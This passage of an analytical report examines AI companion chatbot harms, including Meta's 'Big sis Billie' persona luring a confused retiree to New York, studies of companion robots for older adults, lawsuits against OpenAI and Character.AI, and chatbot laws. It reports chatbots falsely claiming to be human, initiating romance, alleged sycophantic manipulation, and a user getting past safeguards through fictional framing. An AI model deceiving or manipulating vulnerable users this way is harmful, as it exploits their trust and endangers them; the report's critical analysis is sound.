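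*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) draws on the family's account and the chat transcript to describe Wongbandue's exchange with "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta had created for Facebook Messenger. His first message was the letter T, apparently a typo. The chatbot soon began flirting with him, although he never asked for romantic role-play and told it that he had had a stroke and was confused. When it professed romantic feelings, he suggested that they meet first. It proposed a visit, and when he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it assured him that it was. It then gave him an address in New York and a door code.

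On 25 March 2025 his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip. Linda hid his phone, and their son called the police. The police said they could not stop him, but they persuaded him to carry a tracking device. That evening he fell near a car park while hurrying to catch a train and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. The family found the messages only after his fall.

The causal argument is simpler here than in the suicide cases. Wongbandue was travelling to meet someone who did not exist, at an address the chatbot had supplied, so he would almost certainly not have made the trip without its replies. His fall was an accident that nobody could have predicted from the transcript.

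Several design choices made his mistake easier to make. The persona had a young woman's picture and a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. The letters "AI" appeared in smaller type below the name, and the chatbot's first few messages pushed a notice about AI-generated text off the screen. Meta also put the persona's messages in the same inbox as those from his friends and family. Most importantly, the chatbot could start a romance, claim to be real and suggest a meeting. Meta's internal standards allowed romantic role-play with adults and did not restrict the other two behaviours. Current and former employees told Horwitz that these policies reflected the company's emphasis on engagement.

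Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why its chatbots could tell users they were real people. It removed the passages about romance with children but kept those that allowed chatbots to give false information or engage in romance with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie was still inviting a Reuters reporter on a date at a real bar in Manhattan. The investigation Senator Hawley's office announced in August 2025 focused on harm to children.

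*No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) reported in November that Meta's newer chatbot, Muse, engaged in sexual role-play as real people. This does not show whether Muse would tell a confused user that it is human.

Linda had feared that someone was luring her husband to the city to rob him. Horwitz mentions no request for money, but a fraudster could use a chatbot to build the same kind of trust and then ask for money. An operator could also profit without committing fraud if a user who believes a companion is real keeps paying for a subscription to avoid losing that companion.

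### Devices built for older people

Much of the research on AI companionship in later life is about purpose-built devices, which differ greatly from ChatGPT and Billie. One such device, ElliQ, is a lamp-shaped tabletop robot that talks, plays games, gives health reminders and starts conversations several times a day. The table lists five studies of such robots. The details come from *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) and two reviews, *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* and *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026).

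| Robot | Participants | Compared with | Duration | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElliQ | 173 users in North America | Nothing | At least 30 days | 80% felt less lonely with it |
| BOCCO emo | 73 lonely people living alone in or near Tokyo | No robot | 4 weeks | Fell 3.1 points more than without the robot, on a scale from 20 to 80 |
| An AI care robot | 60 people living alone | Control group | 2 months | Improved more than in the control group |
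| Pepper | 33 people in care homes | Control group | 2 weeks | No significant change |
| LOVOT | 15 single people | Nothing | Repeated sessions | Improved |

The ElliQ result is weak evidence. More than a third of the users the researchers approached did not respond, and those who did had used the robot on more days. The robot asked the survey questions, which may have encouraged favourable answers. Employees of its manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, co-wrote the paper. Users got the service free, and some of the agencies and health organisations that supplied the robots paid for it.

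New York State's Office for the Aging has reported a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 ElliQ users. Broadbent and colleagues repeat this figure without explaining whether 95% of users felt less lonely or loneliness scores fell by 95%. They acknowledge that randomised trials are still needed.

The BOCCO emo trial assigned people at random, but trained human operators wrote the robot's replies. Participants spoke to the robot, operators wrote back at any hour of the day or night, and the robot read their answers aloud. The trial therefore tested human company delivered through a machine. Murayama and Takase expect the findings to apply to automated robots because people describe similar experiences with automated robots. Yet their own participants said the human-written replies made the conversations feel authentic.

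The benefit was also modest, at less than half the seven-point difference the researchers had treated as meaningful when planning the trial. Participants saw and phoned friends and relatives about as often as before, so there was no sign that the service replaced human contact within the four weeks. The control group received no substitute activity, so novelty or extra attention may explain part of the effect. SECOM, which helped provide the service, sent its own staff to hand out the questionnaires. Nearly all the participants were women.

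Reviews that pool many studies do not settle the question. Satake and colleagues found mild to moderate improvements in loneliness across ten studies of older people without cognitive impairment, but they could only compare participants' scores before and after using a device. People who volunteer when they feel especially lonely may feel better a month later even without a device. In the Tokyo trial, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without one, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the robot's effect. None of the 17 studies in the review used a validated measure of social isolation, so they cannot show whether the devices replaced human contact.

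Gou and colleagues pooled only randomised trials, eight in all, with 611 participants. Most tested robots or computerised mental exercises. The technology reduced depression slightly, by 0.25 standard deviations. Only three trials measured loneliness. Their combined estimate was a reduction of 0.67 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, which includes both a very large benefit and serious harm.

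### General-purpose chatbots in later life

Even less is known about general-purpose chatbots. Only one of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed used a large language model, and they could not include it in their pooled results because it lacked the necessary averages. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Align With Person‐Centred Principles in Mental Health Nursing?* describes that study, which compared ChatGPT with mindfulness therapy in China. Four people completed the ChatGPT programme and eight completed the mindfulness programme, which is too few to show whether either worked. The researchers also did not assign them at random. Participants valued the company but found ChatGPT robotic.

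*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 and over in Guangzhou, of whom 39% used AI for companionship. The sample was not random, so this share cannot be compared with Pew's 1%. Companionship users scored about 1.2 points lower than non-users on a three-question loneliness scale. The gap was 1.6 points among people with relatively few human contacts and 0.7 points among those with many.

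Among the companionship users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier, even after Chen and colleagues accounted for how often they used it. Companionship use and dependence may therefore have different effects, but the researchers surveyed each person only once, so they cannot tell whether AI use affected loneliness or loneliness affected AI use.

### Dementia, consent and deception

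Studies of people with dementia are small. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes MindTalker, a GPT-4 companion that therapists helped design. Eight people with early-stage dementia tried it for about a month. They liked the novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversation, and they stressed that it could not replace people. Two of the trials that Gou and colleagues pooled, with 24 and 43 participants, tested companion robots. Both measured depression on a scale designed for people with dementia, but neither measured loneliness. None of these studies shows whether a chatbot is safe for someone with advanced dementia.

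Dementia also makes consent harder to obtain. A man might understand in the morning that his companion is software that stores what he tells it, and forget both facts by evening. His agreement when the account opens is therefore not enough. Someone would have to explain the chatbot to him again from time to time, and end its use if he seemed distressed or reluctant.

Billie's claim to be real was plainly deceptive. A harder case is a widow with dementia who talks to her chatbot companion as an old friend, even though her daughter has told her it is a machine. Correcting her every evening might upset her without helping her understand for long, but encouraging her belief would leave her open to exploitation. A reasonable rule is that the chatbot must never claim to be human and must answer truthfully if she asks. Her daughter need not interrupt a comforting conversation to correct her.

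### Safeguards and the risk of paternalism

The evidence for safeguards aimed at older adults comes mostly from Wongbandue's case, which can show how a measure might fail but not how well it works in general. One such safeguard is telling users clearly that they are talking to a chatbot. A small label and an opening notice did not protect him, and the reminder every three hours that New York law requires might never have appeared in an exchange of about a thousand words. He asked the chatbot directly whether it was real, and his daughter believes an honest answer would probably have deterred him.

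A rule against chatbots inviting users to meet in person would have removed the reason for his journey. Users would lose almost nothing, since a chatbot cannot meet them anyway. Operators could still allow an imaginary date in a story, as long as the chatbot did not present it as a real plan. Tests with simulated confused users could show whether a model follows the rule in long conversations.

A user could also choose a contact for the operator to alert, as with OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature. But a system that screened only for signs of suicide would not have flagged Wongbandue's messages. His family knew he was leaving but not that his friend was a chatbot, so a useful alert would have had to include that fact.

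Caregiver settings could let a relative turn off romantic personas or limit purchases. They would not have helped Wongbandue unless his family had known he was using a chatbot. The settings could also expose private conversations or give an abusive relative more control. The trials of companion robots did not test such settings separately. ElliQ has a less intrusive option, a weekly report that users can choose to share with their doctor.

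Critics can fairly object that such protection may become paternalistic. Most older people can choose their own company, including company their children dislike. Even well-meant features can feel demeaning. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which users found robots' unprompted suggestions intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence. Restrictions starting at age 70 would burden many healthy people and fail to protect confused 60-year-olds.

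The objection is weak against rules on honesty and invitations, because they restrict the chatbot rather than the user. Operators could apply these rules at every age. The objection is much stronger against caregiver settings, which should normally require the user's agreement. Someone recently diagnosed with dementia could decide, while they still can, who may change the settings and what that person may see. If someone can no longer make that decision, a caregiver should need legal authority to make it for them and should choose the least restrictive setting that deals with the danger.

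## Legal and moral responsibility for design

No court has yet decided, after a trial, whether a chatbot's operator must pay for a user's death or illness. Judges have mostly ruled on whether and where lawsuits can proceed. Legislators have moved faster, but most of their new rules protect only children.

The argument for holding an operator responsible has four premises: the operator could foresee the harm, it could have chosen a safer design, the design it chose contributed to the harm, and the user's own acts do not break the chain of causation. How much each premise matters depends on the kind of claim.

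### Negligence, product liability and deceptive practices

To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the operator owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Under strict product liability, even a careful company can owe damages for a defective product. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A company may also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about.

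Plaintiffs usually combine several legal claims. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her is suing for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She is also suing for negligent entrustment, a claim people more often bring against someone who lent a car to an unfit driver.

Some plaintiffs also rely on negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law counts as evidence of negligence. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counts four such suits among eight against OpenAI. In a motion included in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers cite California's criminal laws on assisting suicide and involuntary manslaughter. The suits are civil, so they can lead to damages but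 not prison.

Deceptive-practice claims concern what a company told consumers. A state attorney general can usually win one by showing that a statement was likely to mislead people, without having to prove that it injured a particular person. Proving injury is the hardest part of the families' cases. However, any penalties from a deceptive-practice claim generally go to the state.

### Whether operators could foresee the harm

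Fortune reports that the plaintiffs in seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. The press had reported the Belgian death linked to Chai more than a year before that release, and Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI six months before Adam Raine died. OpenAI's own software had flagged hundreds of Raine's messages.

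OpenAI has set out its defense most clearly in a different case, over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

That reply works better against some claims than others. A carmaker is responsible for bad brakes even if it doesn't know who will crash. Similarly, an operator that estimates how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning knows that some of them are at risk, which is enough for a claim about the general design. A claim that OpenAI should have stepped in to help Raine himself depends on what the company knew about him. The flags are the best evidence of that, but if the detector produces many false positives, they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

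Foreseeing harm does not always create a duty to prevent it. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. A chatbot's operator could argue that it owes users no more than a pastor owes the people he counsels. But the plaintiffs in *Nally* accused the pastors of doing too little, whereas Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son dangerous help.

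### Whether a safer design was feasible

Raine's parents allege that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The comparison shows that OpenAI could interrupt a conversation, but not that it could reliably identify which conversations to interrupt. Software can check a request against a list of known songs and books, but it has to infer suicidal intent from what someone writes, and a novelist may write the same words as a person in danger. Ending a conversation could also leave a suicidal person alone at a bad moment. OpenAI could therefore argue that an automatic cut-off was not clearly safer.

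Other changes carried less risk. Most users lose nothing if a chatbot withholds technical information about suicide methods and doesn't discourage someone from telling his family. In Liao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 never gave out information about methods, so developers can train a model to withhold it. However, that result dates from mid-2026, and the plaintiffs must show what was possible in early 2025. California generally bars plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict product liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). OpenAI's later improvements may therefore help the families prove strict liability but not negligence.

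### Whether the design contributed

California juries decide whether a defendant's conduct or product was a "substantial factor" in the harm. It need not be the only cause, but it generally does not count if the same harm would have happened anyway. The plaintiff has to show that it was more likely than not a substantial factor.

Suppose a jury thought there was a 40% chance that Raine would have lived if ChatGPT had consistently urged him to tell his parents. The family would lose on this point, even though a 40% chance of survival is substantial. At 60%, they could recover full damages, less any share for which the jury blamed Raine. Courts therefore require less certainty than a scientist would, but they treat causation as either proven or not proven, even though the evidence for it is a matter of degree.

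Plaintiffs must also connect the harm to the features they call defective. In a motion to the San Francisco Superior Court, their lawyers list persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to keep talking and round-the-clock availability. The evidence that these features affect users is uneven. Sycophancy changed people's judgement in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but giving a model access to earlier chats did not make it more engaging in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A family's case is therefore stronger if it can quote particular harmful replies instead of relying on the list.

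### The user's own acts and OpenAI's terms of use

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal link between someone else's negligence and the death. California courts recognise an exception when the negligence left the person with an uncontrollable impulse. More broadly, a later act does not usually break the link if the risk of that act is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unwatched cannot defend itself by arguing that the patient chose to die.

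OpenAI argues in *Raine* that Adam Raine broke its terms of use, which prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, bypassing its safeguards, and using it under 18 without a parent's consent.

This is a weak contract defence because California lets minors cancel most contracts. It also undermines any claim that OpenAI could not foresee the harm, since banning a use shows that the company had considered it. Manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and someone in a suicidal crisis is much less able than most people to follow a website's terms. OpenAI's claim that he got past warnings by presenting his questions as fiction matters more, because it could persuade a jury to assign him part of the fault. In California, that would reduce the damages but not eliminate them. The weight this claim deserves depends on how easily he could get past the warnings.

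Suzanne Adams was not the user, so she had not agreed to any terms or misused the chatbot. But her son committed a crime when he killed her, and courts are more reluctant to hold a company responsible for a customer's violence than for a defect that injures the customer. Her estate has to show that OpenAI should have foreseen danger to someone outside the conversation.

### Blame when the law awards nothing

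An operator can deserve blame without owing damages. Two teenagers might send the same messages to the same chatbot and get the same dangerous reply, after which one tells his mother and the other dies. The operator may owe millions for the death and nothing in the other case, although it made the same mistake in both. The outcome is a worse guide to blame than what the operator knew, what it could have changed and why it did not.

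A company's motive also affects how much blame it deserves. Jay Edelson, the Raine family's lawyer, told Fortune that the trial would be about whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race. Skipping tests to beat a competitor would be much worse than misjudging a new technology after careful testing. Neither a parent's oversight nor a patient's earlier illness would excuse skipping those tests, because more than one party can be responsible for the same harm.

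If a chatbot comforts far more people than it harms, that is a good reason not to withdraw it, but it does not excuse the operator for leaving a dangerous flaw in place when fixing it would have taken little away from the people it comforts.

### Garcia and the claim that chatbot output is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to punish speech, including through damages in a lawsuit. Courts have used it to protect musicians from claims that a song led a listener to suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI argued that a chatbot's words deserve the same protection and that its users have a right to receive them.

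In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando rejected Character.AI's attempt to end the case on free speech grounds. She accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as not confirming users' ages, rather than the ideas expressed in it. Google, which had ties to the company, remained a defendant. Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

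Judges ruling on such a motion assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that Character.AI had caused the death. Other judges can follow her reasoning but don't have to, and no appeals court will review it in that case because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

The speech defence should probably succeed against some claims and fail against others. Mathias Habib's family alleges that ChatGPT introduced their son to dark philosophical ideas. A bookshop could not be liable for selling him Marcus Aurelius, and a court that punished a chatbot's operator for discussing Stoicism would put much valuable conversation at risk. The family has a stronger argument about ChatGPT's alleged reply when their son asked whether he should die. A reply to one person's stated plan is closer to advice than to literature, and the law already holds doctors responsible for bad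 advice. Claims about age checks, notifications and missing warnings hardly involve the chatbot's opinions.

Operators may also cite Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. It fits chatbots poorly because the operator's own model writes the replies.

### The coordinated California cases

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI from several California counties, including *Raine* and First County Bank's suit for Adams's estate. The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431. According to the San Francisco Superior Court's order, OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the bank opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a judge was assigned to manage them.

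Coordination lets one judge settle shared disputes, such as which internal documents OpenAI must hand over. It doesn't merge the claims, so each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative, and the facts vary a good deal. Of the eight suits that The Volokh Conspiracy lists, five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and others concern delusions in people who survived. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one of the suits over a death, in which the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after the upgrade to GPT-4o.

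By July, OpenAI and Microsoft faced about two dozen cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The San Francisco Focal counted 33 cases in the proceeding by December. Tech Justice Law added invasion of privacy to the usual claims of negligence and defective design in the suits it announced in October.

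Soelberg's estate had also sued OpenAI separately in federal court. OpenAI wanted that case dismissed or paused because of the state proceeding, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because the state cases would not resolve all the claims, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. That same month, a state judge in the *Jane Doe* case ordered OpenAI to keep the former boyfriend's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order shows that a court can act quickly to protect someone from another person's chatbot use, but it was temporary and did not decide who was at fault.

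| Proceeding | What a court has decided | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Most claims could proceed | Nothing between the parties, who agreed to settle |
| *Raine* and the other cases in No. 5431 | One judge will manage them together | Whether OpenAI is liable |
| Soelberg estate's federal suit | It can continue alongside the state cases | Whether OpenAI is liable |
| *Jane Doe* | OpenAI had to keep an account suspended for a time | Whether OpenAI is liable |
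| Suits by Florida and eight other states | No ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law | Whether OpenAI misled consumers, among other claims |

### The suits by nine states

Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in spring 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), and the state filed a civil suit in June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the eight states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical.

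The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. They cite the company's statements to parents, its promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and the ratings that presented its app as suitable for children from age 12 or 13. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Some of the complaints also cover issues well outside mental health, including bad tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes.

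The states can win on deception without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. The speech defence is also weaker here, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But the states must identify statements specific enough to be false. A judge may treat "safe" or "trustworthy" as ordinary sales talk, whereas a court can check a claim about how often a safeguard works. Similar legal claims are before nine state courts, so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another on almost the same facts.

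### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

Even a family that wins a lawsuit may not receive much money. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval.

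Under US law, a bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims must then file them in the bankruptcy, where they usually rank behind secured lenders. If, for example, $20 million were left for ordinary creditors with $200 million in valid claims, each would receive ten cents on the dollar. Insurance might add to that. If the platform is sold in the bankruptcy, the buyer can usually take it over free of the old claims, so suing the buyer for past harm would be difficult.

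Claimants can still pursue a solvent co-defendant such as Google, because the pause does not normally cover one. Conway's decision to keep Google in *Garcia* could therefore matter to later plaintiffs. Families could also lose evidence, because Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18 to the buyer. This protects children's privacy, but families cannot prove what a character wrote unless someone preserves the chats.

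### California's SB 243 and Adam's Law

Statutes can set duties before anyone is harmed. California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. These duties cover users of every age. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

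Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It keeps SB 243's broad definition of a companion chatbot. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect that definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots, but not customer service bots or certain video game characters.

Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those that admit children have further duties from 1 July 2027 under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). They must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. By default, they must turn off push notifications and persistent memory, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Special conditions apply to memory for users aged 16 and 17.

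The statute requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or human, flattering the child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. This list covers most of the behaviour plaintiffs complain of, so families could in future sue for breach of the statute instead of persuading a court that such behaviour is a design defect.

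A child who suffers actual harm from a breach of these duties, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue for damages. Claims for emotional harm require serious distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could cost a company up to $500 million. Independent audits start by 2029, but companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Startups had objected to the cost, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

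Earlier versions of the bill allowed punitive damages and gave operators a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors, but legislators dropped these stronger provisions (CalMatters, 2026). Families can still bring ordinary negligence and product liability claims because the law expressly leaves other duties and remedies in place.

The timetable also appears to leave a gap. SB 243 gave known minors a break reminder every three hours and some protection from sexual content. Adam's Law repeals those provisions when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of their replacements do not apply until July.

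### Whether Adam's Law requires operators to alert parents

The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, released when the legislature passed the bill, said it required notice to a parent if there was a credible threat of imminent self-harm. The enacted text requires less. An operator that finds a credible and imminent threat must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or both, so it can comply without telling a parent.

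If the operator chooses to notify a parent, it must tell the child, and it must not send the notice if doing so risks serious harm to the child. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of substantial risk. This may explain why accounts of the law differ.

A stricter duty applies after serious harm. An operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed, "based on the child user's conversations", must notify a parent, if practicable, and must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. If this law had applied in March 2025, OpenAI might have had to notify Raine's parents after he uploaded photographs of injuries. The law does not define "knows", so this would have depended on whether the word covers material that a company's software has received but no employee has seen.

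### Other American laws and bills

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect and respond to signs of suicidal ideation and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Another New York law, S9051B, takes effect in January 2027. Colorado passed a chatbot law in 2026 that requires operators of publicly available conversational AI to estimate users' ages. Eichen and Leong note that many other states protect minors only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Such a rule can give operators an incentive to avoid learning users' ages.

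Senator Steve Padilla, who co-wrote Adam's Law, said in the California State Senate announcement that California was filling a "regulatory void" left by the federal government. Two U.S. Senate bills from autumn 2025 would fill part of it. The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for minors and require age verification. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court, which would settle one of the main disputes in the California cases.

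### Britain, the European Union and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, but it left out some that only hold private conversations. The government said in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. Those duties cover offences such as encouraging or assisting suicide.

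The European Union's AI Act requires operators to make clear that users are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It also prohibits AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social circumstances, in ways that seriously distort their behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An EU directive on product liability applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological damage. Under the directive, courts can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A European family in the Raines' position could therefore have an easier case than an American one, provided its country has put the directive into national law.

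Australia's rules focus on children. Since March 2026, industry codes enforced by the country's online safety regulator have required companion chatbots to keep minors away from sexual content and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

### Whether any of these laws protects older adults

None of these American chatbot laws gives older adults special protection. The table shows what each law would offer a confused 76-year-old such as Thongbue Wongbandue if it applied where he lived.

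| Law | Users covered | What he would gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, as amended | All ages | Crisis referral, and notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled |
| Adam's Law | Under 18s | Usually nothing |
| New York's 2025 law | All ages | Crisis response and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human |
| EU AI Act | All ages | Notice that the chatbot is AI, and a ban on exploiting weakness due to age or disability |
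| Australian codes | Mainly under 18s | Little |

SB 243's test protects him poorly. A court might find that a reasonable person would have noticed the small "AI" label beside Big sis Billie's name, and the law would then require no further notice. People whose judgement falls short of the reasonable person's are the most likely to be deceived. The preamble to the EU's Act addresses this with an instruction to operators to take account of users who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

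Adam's Law could help him by accident if an operator chose not to determine its users' ages. The operator would then have to treat every user as a child, so its chatbot could not claim to be human or profess love to anyone. Few operators are likely to choose this, because the law's time limits for children would then apply to adults too.

General consumer law offers some help. California, for instance, allows extra penalties for unfair business practices aimed at people aged 65 and over. But someone has to notice the harm before a prosecutor can act, and Wongbandue's family found his messages only after his fall. Legislators could extend the ban on chatbots claiming to be human to all users without requiring anyone to prove their age.

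## Crisis referral and alerts to other people

California and New York require chatbots to refer suicidal users to help, but referral protects people only if the software detects the risk, the chatbot offers help, the person contacts someone, and that contact lowers the risk. Losses at each step add up. In a hypothetical example, software detects 90 of 100 people at risk and the chatbot offers help to 81 of them. If a fifth of those get in touch, only about 16 people reach anyone.

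### Detecting risk

One of the best-documented crisis detectors belonged to Koko, an anonymous app where strangers help one another with stressful situations. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports its performance on more than 10,000 posts that trained people had labelled. The detector flagged 64% of the posts that suggested a crisis and about 2% of the others, and nine in ten of its flags were correct.

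A detector with the same error rates would raise a much higher share of false alarms on ChatGPT, because a far smaller share of users is at risk. Koko's figures imply that roughly a fifth of the test posts suggested a crisis, whereas OpenAI's estimate is 0.15% of weekly users. At that rate, only about 5% of the detector's alerts would be correct.

A user's denial does not reliably show that a crisis flag was wrong. Koko flagged 1,580 people during the study, and about a third of them denied being in a crisis. Some said the software had made a mistake, and others said they had been writing about someone else. But among those who later answered a follow-up question, more than 40% of each group said they had used a crisis service. Some of the denials were therefore probably untrue, and an operator that counted every denial as a false positive would underestimate its detector's accuracy.

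### Offering help

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research that found chatbots frequently recognise distress but don't refer the user to anyone. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, general-purpose chatbots nearly always gave a referral once the user described a plan, but companion chatbots rarely did.

ChatGPT also has a referral feature that does not depend on the wording of its reply. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, users may see a small message such as "Help is available" when the company's systems detect possible distress. A partner organisation, ThroughLine, supplies helplines for the user's location, which should prevent ChatGPT from giving numbers for the wrong country, as many chatbots did in earlier tests. OpenAI doesn't share the conversation with the crisis line, which protects the user's privacy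 but means that users who contact the line must explain their situation again.

### Whether people get in touch

Many people turn to a chatbot because they do not want to contact a person. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had used AI in a mental health crisis. Some could not get professional help. Others feared burdening the people around them, and a phone number does little for someone with that fear.

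Three randomised trials tested whether a short automated exercise could overcome such reluctance. In the Koko trial, everyone the software flagged saw a list of crisis services. The app then asked a randomly chosen half how likely they were to use one. Those who did not answer "very likely" could pick from a menu of common worries and read a brief reply to each. More than half of these users said they just wanted to chat, and 42.5% said they did not want anyone to call the police. The app told those worried about the police that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

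*Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) tested a one-minute exercise on people whom social media platforms had flagged and sent to Koko. The comparison group received a referral to 988. Ten minutes later, hopelessness had fallen about a third of a standard deviation more in the exercise group than in the comparison group.

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch trial, which took place on the website of the national helpline, where visitors can take a self-test for suicidal thoughts. The researchers randomly assigned 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts and little interest in calling to two groups. All of them said what was holding them back, and then one group read general advice while the other read a message about their particular worry, with quotations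 from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The most common worry was that their problems were not serious enough.

| Trial | What the researchers counted | Without the exercise | With the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | People who said they had used a crisis service | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Cohen and colleagues | People who said they had used the resources they received | 38.6% | 78.0% |
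| Van der Burgt and colleagues | People who clicked a link to the helpline | 35.7% | 33.1% |

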